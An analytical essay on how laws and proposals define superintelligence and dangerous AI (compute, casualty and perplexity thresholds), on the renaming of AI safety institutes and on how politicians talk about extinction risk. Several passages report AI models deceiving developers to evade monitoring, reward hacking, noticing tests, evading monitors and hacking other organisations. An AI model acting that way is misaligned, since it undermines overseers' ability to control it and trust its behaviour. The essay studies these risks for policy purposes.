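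Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament uses a definition based on a system's power over human institutions, with no comparison to human intelligence. The definition, which Pinsent Masons quote, covers a system that can seriously damage the country's security "because of its capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. It would probably exclude a model that beats every chemist at chemistry and does nothing else, but it would include a less intelligent system that could take over the army's communications. This fits the worry about control well, but prosecutors would have to prove what a system could do to a government before the system had done it.

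The scale that Lord Tarassenko recommended to the Lords comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare a system mostly with adults who have the relevant skill:

- An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person.
- A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult.
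- An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile.
- A "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th percentile.
- A "superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

Morris and colleagues grade narrow and general systems separately, and reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a general system at the top level. Their scale improves on "match or exceed" because it specifies which people to compare the machine with and how many of them it has to beat. But they left the choice of tasks to later work. A court could not apply the scale without a list of tasks, and a model might be superhuman on one reasonable list and expert on another.

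### Counting casualties

California's law on advanced AI defines "catastrophic risk" rather than superintelligence. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research website, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage this risk, but it does not ban models that pose it.

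People can count casualties without agreeing on what intelligence is. But someone has to estimate the risk before an incident, and "material" doesn't specify a probability. One engineer may consider a one in 10,000 chance material, while another may draw the line at one in 100. The words "single incident" also exclude some serious harms. If a chatbot separately encouraged 60 people to kill themselves over a year, their deaths would probably not count as a single incident.

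California's figure of 50 is also a political choice, because research on AI could not show what the right number is. A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 uses a similar idea, "critical harm", but starts at 100 people. A cyberattack on a hospital that killed 70 patients could meet California's threshold and miss the Illinois one, unless it also did $1 billion of damage.

California has partly dealt with the problem of rules that apply only after people have died. Its separate definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody dies, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

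### Counting operations and dollars

Both states also have to specify which models they mean. In California, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, covers a model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or it "has a compute cost that exceeds $100,000,000".

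The two Illinois tests are roughly equivalent at recent prices. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If the price of computation halved, the same training would cost about $69 million, and the model would meet only the test based on the number of operations. The bill as introduced doesn't specify whose prices to use, which matters for a company that owns its chips.

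Companies normally want to stay below a threshold like this, but under Illinois's SB 3444 they might want to be above it. The bill would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A campaigner who demands a lower threshold because it sounds stricter would therefore be unintentionally asking to extend this protection to more companies.

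The bigger difficulty is that models can become more capable without more computation. Better algorithms explain much of this. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, adds that Jared Kaplan thinks a developer may become able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above that figure. Since June, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, which the European Union already uses.

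In California this also affects the casualty threshold, because only a frontier model can create a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense. If a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations helped somebody kill thousands of people, the deaths would fall outside the definition. The state's description of disaster is fairly sensible, but it excludes capable models trained with too few operations to count as frontier models.

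Companies could also split the work between models by training a large one and using its output to teach a small one. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for keeping AI under human control, counts the large model's training towards the small one's total. It gives example limits of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for a running model. The second limit makes sense if the worry is how fast a machine can act, which the American thresholds don't cover.

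### Measuring surprise

Altman and Brockman's yardstick is perplexity, which measures the model that pretraining produces, not the resources used to produce it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Constantin reported that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure on 22 November and published scores for OpenAI's models.

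*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity as a model's overall "surprise" at a text. Suppose the next three words of a story are "closed the door", and the model, before seeing each word, gives it a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 respectively. The product of these probabilities is 1/64. Because there are three words, the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

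Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the three words carry 1, 2 and 3 bits of surprise. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2<sup>2</sup>, or 4. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better prediction. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would commit to not going below an agreed level until they could understand and monitor what their models do well enough.

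Pachocki had good reasons for choosing perplexity. It sums up a wide range of ability in one number, and models do not max it out as they do ordinary tests. It could also warn of abilities nobody has thought to test, and engineers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But the number depends on how a model splits text. If a model gives a whole word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on that word is 8. If it splits the same word into three pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although the whole word still has a probability of 1/8. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, an online tutorial, therefore warns against comparing the perplexities of models with different vocabularies.

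Engineers can fix this problem by averaging over letters instead of pieces, but laboratories also use different test material. OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished code, where GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Anthropic gives 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but because the tests differ, these figures don't show which model is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could put together a shared test fairly easily. That seems right, though the body would have to keep the test secret from the companies, since a model could memorise it.

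Perplexity can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A answers two questions, each time giving the right answer a probability of 45% and a wrong one 55%. It gets both wrong, with a perplexity of about 2.2. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one question and 5% on the other. It gets one right, but its perplexity is worse, at about 4.7. Veličković and colleagues show mathematically that perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models. This matters less for a safety limit, which requires only a rough measure of how powerful a model is.

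### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is more serious because it concerns large differences in ability. The table shows the scores 机器之心 reported for OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
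| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was clearly more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although almost three years separated them. Loss alone would have shown very little of the progress made in that time.

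Since early 2026 the mismatch has reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much. The faster fall in loss also gives negotiators less time. At the older rate, OpenAI would have taken about 16 months to reach a limit set 0.03 below its best model's loss. At the new rate, it would take about ten weeks.

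Kaplan's second objection was that laboratories could game the measure. A company under a limit would want its loss to look worse than it is, and customers would not care, because they pay for the finished product. Engineers could change the last part of pretraining, or train the model for a task slightly different from predicting the next word, then make up the difference with reinforcement learning. Making a model look bad on the capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

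As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues suggest that a company could probably build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would satisfy any perplexity limit. They expect auditors to notice a trick like this. They are less sure what auditors should do about a company that changes its training method for a plausible technical reason and happens to get a worse score.

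Finally, Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and if engineers design a reward badly, the model can learn to earn it without doing what they wanted. As evidence, Kaplan cited automated checks for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. But four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested, which could have made its score look better.

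Better pretraining also creates a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit, because it would slow things down somewhat and give the companies a first shared standard to amend. They hold this view even though they think post-training alone might already be enough to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. They also worry that laboratories would keep discovering better methods during the limit and leap ahead once it ended. They treat Kaplan's objections as reasons to add more rules, which is fairly close to Kaplan's own proposal to keep the loss as an early warning alongside other measures.

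### Which rules would cover Claude Fable 5.2?

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most capable model Anthropic had released. Like its main rivals, it can write software, do advanced mathematics and answer medical questions. It scored 179.4 on Anthropic's capability index, about 30 points above o3. Anthropic's testers gave GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4 under somewhat different conditions. These scores compare models with one another, so they don't measure how many people Fable 5.2 would outperform at any task.

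| Definition | Does it cover Fable 5.2? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Probably | Which people count as the standard, and how many domains make a "broad range" |
| Sobel's bill | Probably not | Whether the model could overpower or evade the authorities badly enough to endanger national security |
| Google DeepMind's top level | Probably not | Whether it outperforms everybody across a wide range of tasks |
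| California's "catastrophic risk" | Unclear | Whether training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, if so, how large the risk is |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Unclear | The number of operations or the cost of computation |
| A perplexity limit | No answer yet | Where the limit sits |

The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't specify whether the standard is an average adult or a leading specialist in each field. Fable 5.2 easily meets the average-adult standard in many fields, since the average adult can't program or read a scan, but it's less clear whether it meets the specialist standard. A prosecutor would naturally choose the average adult.

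Under Sobel's bill, the best evidence for covering a model like this would be the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had admitted that their systems broke into other organisations' computers. That is alarming, but getting past a company's defences is a long way from making a government ineffective. (It also involved earlier models.)

Outsiders cannot apply the computation thresholds, because McCandlish's statement covered "most" Claude models without listing them. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, another user, Vladimir Nesov, noted that the statement was consistent with the Fable models having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A regulator with access to Anthropic's records could quickly check whether they did.

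A minimum perplexity of 0.240 on Anthropic's scale would rule out Fable 5.2, at 0.237, but allow the related model Opus 5.5, at 0.243. A minimum of 0.230 would allow both and rule out an unreleased model that Anthropic had in November, at 0.225. Whoever set the minimum would in effect be choosing which of these models to allow.

The rules in the table disagree partly because they have different purposes. California requires companies to disclose how they manage danger, and it makes sense for that duty to begin well before a model could threaten a government. A ban with prison sentences needs a much higher threshold. People who cite one of these laws as "the" legal definition of dangerous AI are likely to mislead their listeners.

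### The trouble with "match"

If the Sanders–Casar definition covers Fable 5.2, it bans a product that people already use. This is because the definition includes systems that "match" people, while superintelligence normally means AI that goes well beyond them. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term, reserved it for an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains. A system that only matches people is human-level AI, which many companies openly want to build. Sanders's office used different wording in a press statement quoted by Gizmodo, which refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

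An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, has a narrower definition. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it covers AI that can operate on its own for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. A system has to meet all three conditions. Sanders and Casar's definition also includes "match or exceed", but it joins its two conditions with "or", so a model that matches people and poses no threat to any government still counts as superintelligent. The 2025 bill had less need for a narrow definition, since it would only have required tests.

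Defenders of the Sanders–Casar wording could reply that it deliberately leaves a safety margin. If one program matches a good engineer, a company can run a million copies at many times human speed, and together they would surpass any human team. A ban that started only above human level might therefore take effect too late. The clause about easy modification rests on similar reasoning, and the figures for GPT-4o and o3 partly support it. OpenAI gained 22 points on the capability index with almost no change in pretraining loss, though the work was probably not easy.

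They could also point to the rest of the bill. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and then have that agency monitor leading models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Courts usually try to read a statute so that every part has some effect. If every leading model were already superintelligent, the agency would have almost nothing to monitor, so a judge might conclude that Congress meant something more powerful than today's models.

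I find the safety margin a better defence than the appeal to judges. Nobody considers a speed limit dishonest for being lower than the speed at which cars leave the road, but highway authorities don't claim the two speeds are the same. Someone who signs a petition against superintelligence may not realise they have asked for their coding assistant to be destroyed. Sanders and Casar could keep the margin and call their proposal a ban on human-level AI, which would probably attract less support but would tell people what they were supporting. Relying on judges is risky when the penalty is 20 years in prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

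### Numbers or judgement

The more precise a rule is, the less it tends to address what people fear. People are not afraid of computation itself, but lawmakers chose a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations because companies can calculate it, inspectors can check it, and the largest models used to be the most capable. As algorithms improved, the threshold remained just as easy to check but became a much less informative measure of ability. Perplexity is closer to ability than computation is, but companies have more ways to distort it.

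A definition based on "capability to neutralise human authorities" will not go out of date, and developers could not get around it on a technicality. But two honest experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies, and a court would have to decide between them. Judges have long applied rules with vague terms, such as a ban on "vehicles" in a park, partly because they can wait for a disputed case to arise. A ruling on a superintelligence may come too late to help if the court has to wait until somebody has built it.

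Lawmakers can combine the two kinds of rule. They could use a number to select which models get inspected, and have inspectors apply the broad standard before release. This would limit the harm from a wrong number. If it were too low, inspectors would waste some time on harmless models, and the regulator could raise it without asking a legislature to redefine superintelligence. A number that is too high is worse because dangerous models would escape inspection, so the number should start low.

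Kaplan's proposal has something like this structure. It would track the loss, the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research with people still involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, with access to unreleased models. Those evaluators would still need to know what to do when the measures conflict, for example when a model has a modest loss, scores high on the capability index and can evade its monitors. A regulator could write down in advance what to do in that case, without first deciding whether the model is superintelligent.

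## What has been hard to say about AI risk, and what changed?

A good definition is of little use if people avoid the word. In 2025 the British and American governments took "safety" out of the names of the institutes that test advanced AI. Not long before, staff in the British Parliament had told campaigners that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction". A word is taboo only if speakers lose standing, funding or office for using it. Both of these words look taboo, but governments also drop words because the job has changed, or to give the impression that it has.

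### How the institutes lost "safety"

| When | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| By January 2026 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Consortium (US) | Artificial Intelligence Consortium |

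Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British name change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributes the change to the institute's work on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". In a letter to a committee chair, Kyle (2025) added that the name matched what the public expected of such a body.

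The United States gave a more combative reason. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed center would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would help resist foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome. A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center, also renamed its consortium of outside partners. According to The National (2026), NIST explained that the consortium had "newly expanded goals", including the adoption of AI.

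British ministers have explained the international network's new name only indirectly. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in January 2026 that the network existed to "advance the science of AI evaluations", according to Hansard. That is a fair description of what testing institutes do, and one the US government could accept.

### A new job or a forbidden word?

When the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name, it mainly changed how it presented the work. Kyle promised that the work "won't change", and if the institute's priorities had always been the same, a change of mandate can't explain the new name. The obvious defence of the new name is that "security" is a clearer description of an institute that studies weapons and hacking, since "safety" had come to cover everything from bias to extinction.

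The timing suggests that the British government may have wanted another word for "safety" to stay on good terms with Washington, though the evidence is circumstantial and Kyle gave no such reason. Three days before his announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. President Trump had already cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

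Even so, the word "safety" was hardly taboo in Britain. Kyle's announcement said the government's main job was to keep citizens "safe and protected". Lord Markham praised "the AI Safety Institute" in the Lords almost a year after it was renamed, and nobody corrected him. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeats an observation that the government's Plan for Change never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat", but a plan for growth might leave them out simply because it is promotional.

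More importantly, the institute kept working on the subject. In January 2026 Lloyd listed AI's ability to evade human control among the institute's priorities. In November the institute warned the Prime Minister, in a letter that Byrne quotes, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". If the subject had been taboo, the institute would not have written that letter and the Prime Minister would not have published it.

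The American case is harder to judge. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards and had an interest in the institute's survival, so it had reason to stress continuity. Both readings may be partly right. Tests of whether AI models help people make chemical weapons could continue much as before, but a centre limited to "demonstrable risks" has less reason to study loss of control, which nobody can demonstrate yet.

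NIST came closer to imposing a taboo in March 2025. According to Biometric Update, it told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. These scientists were not government employees, but they presumably risked losing the partnership if they insisted on the old terms. If the report is accurate, NIST went beyond a mandate by directing what the scientists called their work as well as what they worked on.

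The instruction was probably not aimed at talk of extinction. It followed an order from Trump against "ideological bias" in AI, and WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported in July that the White House also planned to remove diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI. Officials seem to have removed "safety" along with the words around it. They did not object to alarming language as such, since another order Trump signed that month described diversity programmes and similar ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI".

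### Worrying in private

People rarely announce that they are keeping quiet, so the evidence about self-censorship comes from witnesses, most of whom have an agenda. The most detailed account is *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, who leads the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a British group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's first campaign statement opened with the risk of extinction. The group showed the text to MPs and their staff, who all predicted that nobody would sign something "with the word extinction in it".

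The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, because they thought they were taking a bigger risk. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that, supporters began to introduce colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and the number grew faster. By February 2026, more than 100 politicians had signed.

The MPs and staffers were predicting what other people would do. If every MP believes colleagues would find the subject ridiculous, they may all stay silent even if most are worried, and their silence then confirms the belief. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that such a silence can end abruptly, because each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. ControlAI's slow start and rapid growth fit that pattern well.

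They also fit the explanation that most politicians had never thought about AI risk. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using a chatbot for small tasks. One staffer, who considered ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes", was not suppressing a fear of extinction. About a third of the lawmakers in this earlier round backed the statement when asked, but they could have been waiting for permission or could have just learned something. The accelerating growth doesn't show which, because news also spreads faster as more people know it. To find out, ControlAI would have had to ask politicians before each briefing what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed.

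ControlAI clearly has an interest in this account, since it drafted Alex Sobel's bill and a story in which patient campaigners break a silence is good publicity for patient campaigning. The growth in support can be checked because the signatures are public, but the claim about the earlier fear depends on García Martínez's word.

The fear of ridicule had some basis. In March 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing asked about a researcher's warning that everyone on Earth would die if AI development continued, and people in the room laughed. Some politicians spoke anyway. Lord Fairfax spoke explicitly of extinction in the Lords on 8 January 2026 and reminded the House that he had spoken on the subject two years earlier, when he quoted Dylan Thomas on "the dying of the light" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Peers may find it easier to raise the subject because they don't depend on voters.

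People inside AI companies had other reasons to keep quiet. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023, saying he could then discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public, and six of them withheld their names. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Outsiders could read the contracts that former employees described, so they did not have to rely on the word of people who may have had grudges. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help an engineer in that position, but it would not help an MP who keeps quiet for fear of being laughed at.

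Campaigners have developed ways around the embarrassment. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* acknowledges that raising the subject can "feel awkward" and recommends starting with shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended. It also prefers "human extinction" to "existential risk", so its advice is to approach the subject gradually, not to avoid it. ControlAI puts extinction in its first sentence but attributes the warning to Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. García Martínez explains that when a campaigner asserts the risk, the listener asks "How so?" and the campaigner has to prove it. When the listener is looking at a page of famous names, the conversation doesn't start with that demand for proof.

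### What speakers deny before they warn

The parliamentary record is better evidence than memory because the speakers weren't trying to prove a point about taboos. Five of the ten peers who debated superintelligence on 29 January 2026 praised AI before they warned about it. Lord Hunt's "I am no Luddite" is the best-known example. Lord Clement-Jones said he was "optimistic about AI's potential", then that he was "increasingly alarmed", and Markham began by calling AI "a massive force for good". In an MPs' debate the previous month, one speaker described AI-designed medicines, then skipped "many other benefits" to save time and moved on to "the bad" (Westminster Brief).

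The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, did much the same on 30 November. He told the Liaison Committee that he did not want to alarm anybody or "to create a sense that all is doom". He had also taken "considerable advice" before raising the matter, though a prime minister would be careful with most bad news that might frighten investors.

These speakers' denials are specific enough to suggest a taboo. Their concessions alone would not, because conceding something to the other side is an ancient debating technique and they probably do think AI is useful. But peers who call for safer aircraft rarely begin by denying that they are against flying. Lord Strasburger insisted that the scenarios he described were "not mere science fiction". In an article for RUSI, a defence think tank, Des Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote that the scientists giving the warning were neither outsiders "nor doom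 mongers". A call for a ban in PoliticsHome started with decades of films about killer machines before turning to the real ones. The speakers expected their audience to think of Luddites, doom and cinema, and they addressed those associations first.

Lord Patel's speech complicates this. He doubted that a moratorium would work, and he asked the other peers to forgive him for taking "a slightly different view". This may have been mere politeness. But half the speakers in the debate wanted a moratorium or a ban, two of them had thanked ControlAI for its support, and only the sceptic apologised for his view. This suggests that how hard it is to express a view on AI risk depends on who is listening.

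### Putting a price on catastrophe

Some things remain hard to say even when everyone agrees the danger is real. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what happens when people weigh a sacred value, such as a human life, against an ordinary one, such as money. He called this a taboo trade-off. He called a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

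In one experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In another, he had one liver for two dying boys. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

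Participants thought better of Robert if he took his time choosing between the boys, but worse of him if he took his time choosing between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny.

A minister who takes AI risk seriously has to weigh the cost of reducing it against the lives that might be saved. Suppose a scheme for inspecting AI models costs £500 million and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in Britain by one in a million. Britain has about 69 million people, so the scheme would save 69 lives on average. British officials value preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, which puts the benefit at about £140 million, and the scheme fails the test. If it reduces the chance by one in 100,000, the benefit is about £1.4 billion and it passes. The decision depends on how much the scheme reduces the risk, which nobody knows, but a minister who asked for an estimate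 in public would seem to be working out whether the population was worth saving.

Politicians have ways to avoid this. Clement-Jones told the Lords that growth and safety "are not mutually exclusive", which is often true but doesn't help when they conflict. Strasburger rejected any trade-off, saying that even a 1% risk "would be unthinkable" in aviation. Markham weighed one danger against another, worrying about superintelligence in Western hands but more about North Korea or al-Qaeda getting it first. That makes the choice a tragic one, the kind Tetlock's participants respected.

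Tetlock's experiment involved a named child, not a small risk spread over a whole population, and it had nothing to do with AI. People seem to tolerate the price put on road deaths, perhaps because few hear about it. But the experiment suggests why the four principles Burnham announced in November left out a definition of "acceptable harms", the first item on the Commons committee's list of gaps. To define them, the government would have to publish how much danger it would accept in return for the benefits of AI.

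British regulators have done this before. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), the Health and Safety Executive proposed that nobody living near a large industrial plant should face more than a one-in-10,000 chance a year of being killed by it. It called this limit "tolerable", which it distinguished from "acceptable". People might put up with such a risk for the sake of electricity, but they could expect the operator to keep reducing it. The committee might have more success if it asked which harms are tolerable.

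### How far had the taboo weakened by autumn 2026?

In January 2026 Baroness Foster asked the government to "formally acknowledge extinction risk" as a national security priority. She also described a cyberattack. In her reply, Lloyd credited Foster with having spoken about "AI cyber capabilities" and did not mention extinction.

By September more than 70 MPs and peers were willing to ask Burnham for a ban, in a letter that ControlAI published. Stan lists 15 former ministers among them, and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, who is not easy to dismiss as a crank. But the signatories were only about one in 20 of the members of the two Houses, and former ministers have less to lose than serving ones, who must support government policy or resign. The letter called superintelligence a "national and international security threat", using the same respectable word, "security", that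 Kyle had used.

Company employees were speaking more freely too. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill when Sanders and Greg Casar presented it in the United States. The same month, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported. Hinton had left his employer before speaking, but Hubinger did not have to. Anthropic's chief executive gives similar warnings, however, so the example may not hold for other companies.

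Candidates for office were slower to talk about AI risk. In September, Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that they had "got to start talking about it now", which suggests that most had not yet started.

Campaigners probably made AI risk a respectable subject for backbenchers, and cyberattacks then made it hard for ministers to avoid. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the bills in both countries to growing fear that AI systems will escape human control. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer must have added to that fear, but it cannot have started the shift in Parliament, because ControlAI already had more than 100 supporters in December 2025. Ministers moved later. When Burnham spoke in November, he pointed out that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous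 six months combined, and his own work and pensions department had just suffered an attack.

Burnham's language on 30 November would have been surprising from a minister in January. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point", and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". In the written version from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham still doesn't use the word "extinction", but he hopes that other governments will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on "AI safety", 21 months after Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name.

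## How do diplomats proceed when they cannot agree what a word means?

If other governments join Burnham's Manchester Compact, their diplomats will have to agree on a text about "safety" and "control" while disagreeing about what both words mean. Diplomats have long experience of this. Sometimes they write a glossary, as the nuclear powers have. At other times they do without one and use set phrases whose strength all sides understand, choose words that each side can read in its own way, or negotiate a definition and a rule at the same time.

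### Polite words for threats

In *Diplomacy* (1939), the former British diplomat Harold Nicolson explained how governments could threaten one another without being rude. They used set phrases, each of which stood for a known degree of seriousness. The table gives some of his examples, roughly from mildest to gravest.

| What a government wrote | What the other government understood |
|---|---|
| It "cannot remain indifferent to" a dispute | It will intervene |
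| It views the matter "with grave concern" | It will take a strong line |
| It would have "carefully to reconsider" its position | Friendship is about to turn into hostility |
| It will "claim a free hand" | It may break off relations |
| It would regard a step as "an unfriendly act" | It is threatening war |
| It wants a reply by six o'clock on a certain evening | This is an ultimatum |

A minister could raise the pressure one step at a time, and the other government could give way at any step without seeming to surrender to an insult. Giving way is much harder for someone who has just been called a Luddite or a paid shill.

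Even professional diplomats had to rely on context to know what "ultimatum" meant. Sir Ernest Satow's *A Guide to Diplomatic Practice* (1917), long the standard British manual, explains that the word usually implies a threat of force. But negotiators also used it for their last offer when they planned only to leave the talks if the other side refused.

In March 1895 Edward Grey, then a junior minister, told the House of Commons that a French expedition to the upper Nile would be "an unfriendly act". The French ambassador complained, so his government had evidently understood the coded warning, but France sent an expedition anyway. In 1898 it met a British force at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and the two countries came close to war.

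Nicolson acknowledged that the public, and sometimes ministers, did not know what the phrases meant to diplomats. A careless speaker could use one by accident and make a small quarrel look dangerous. In a real crisis, people might conclude from the moderate wording that the alarmists had exaggerated. Nicolson also remembered a consul-general who had a subordinate in the last stages of delirium tremens and reported that the man did not take the care of his health that his doctors would recommend.

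British officials now discuss AI with similar restraint but without an agreed code, so citizens hear understated language without knowing how serious a warning it is. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the ministers' "serious risks" is graver than the AI Security Institute's "significant limitations", or whether Burnham's "dangerous tipping point" commits him to anything.

The old phrases kept their value because governments used them repeatedly and remembered what followed. A ministry that called something an unfriendly act and then did nothing would find that other governments discounted its next warning. People who warn about AI seldom put their credibility at stake in this way, because the events they warn of are rare or still to come. (OpenAI's costly pause in training is a partial exception.)

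The public can learn a graded scale if they encounter it often enough. Many people in Britain know that a red weather warning is worse than an amber one, and they can compare the warning with the weather that follows. They would get far less practice with a scale for loss of control over AI.

### One resolution, two readings

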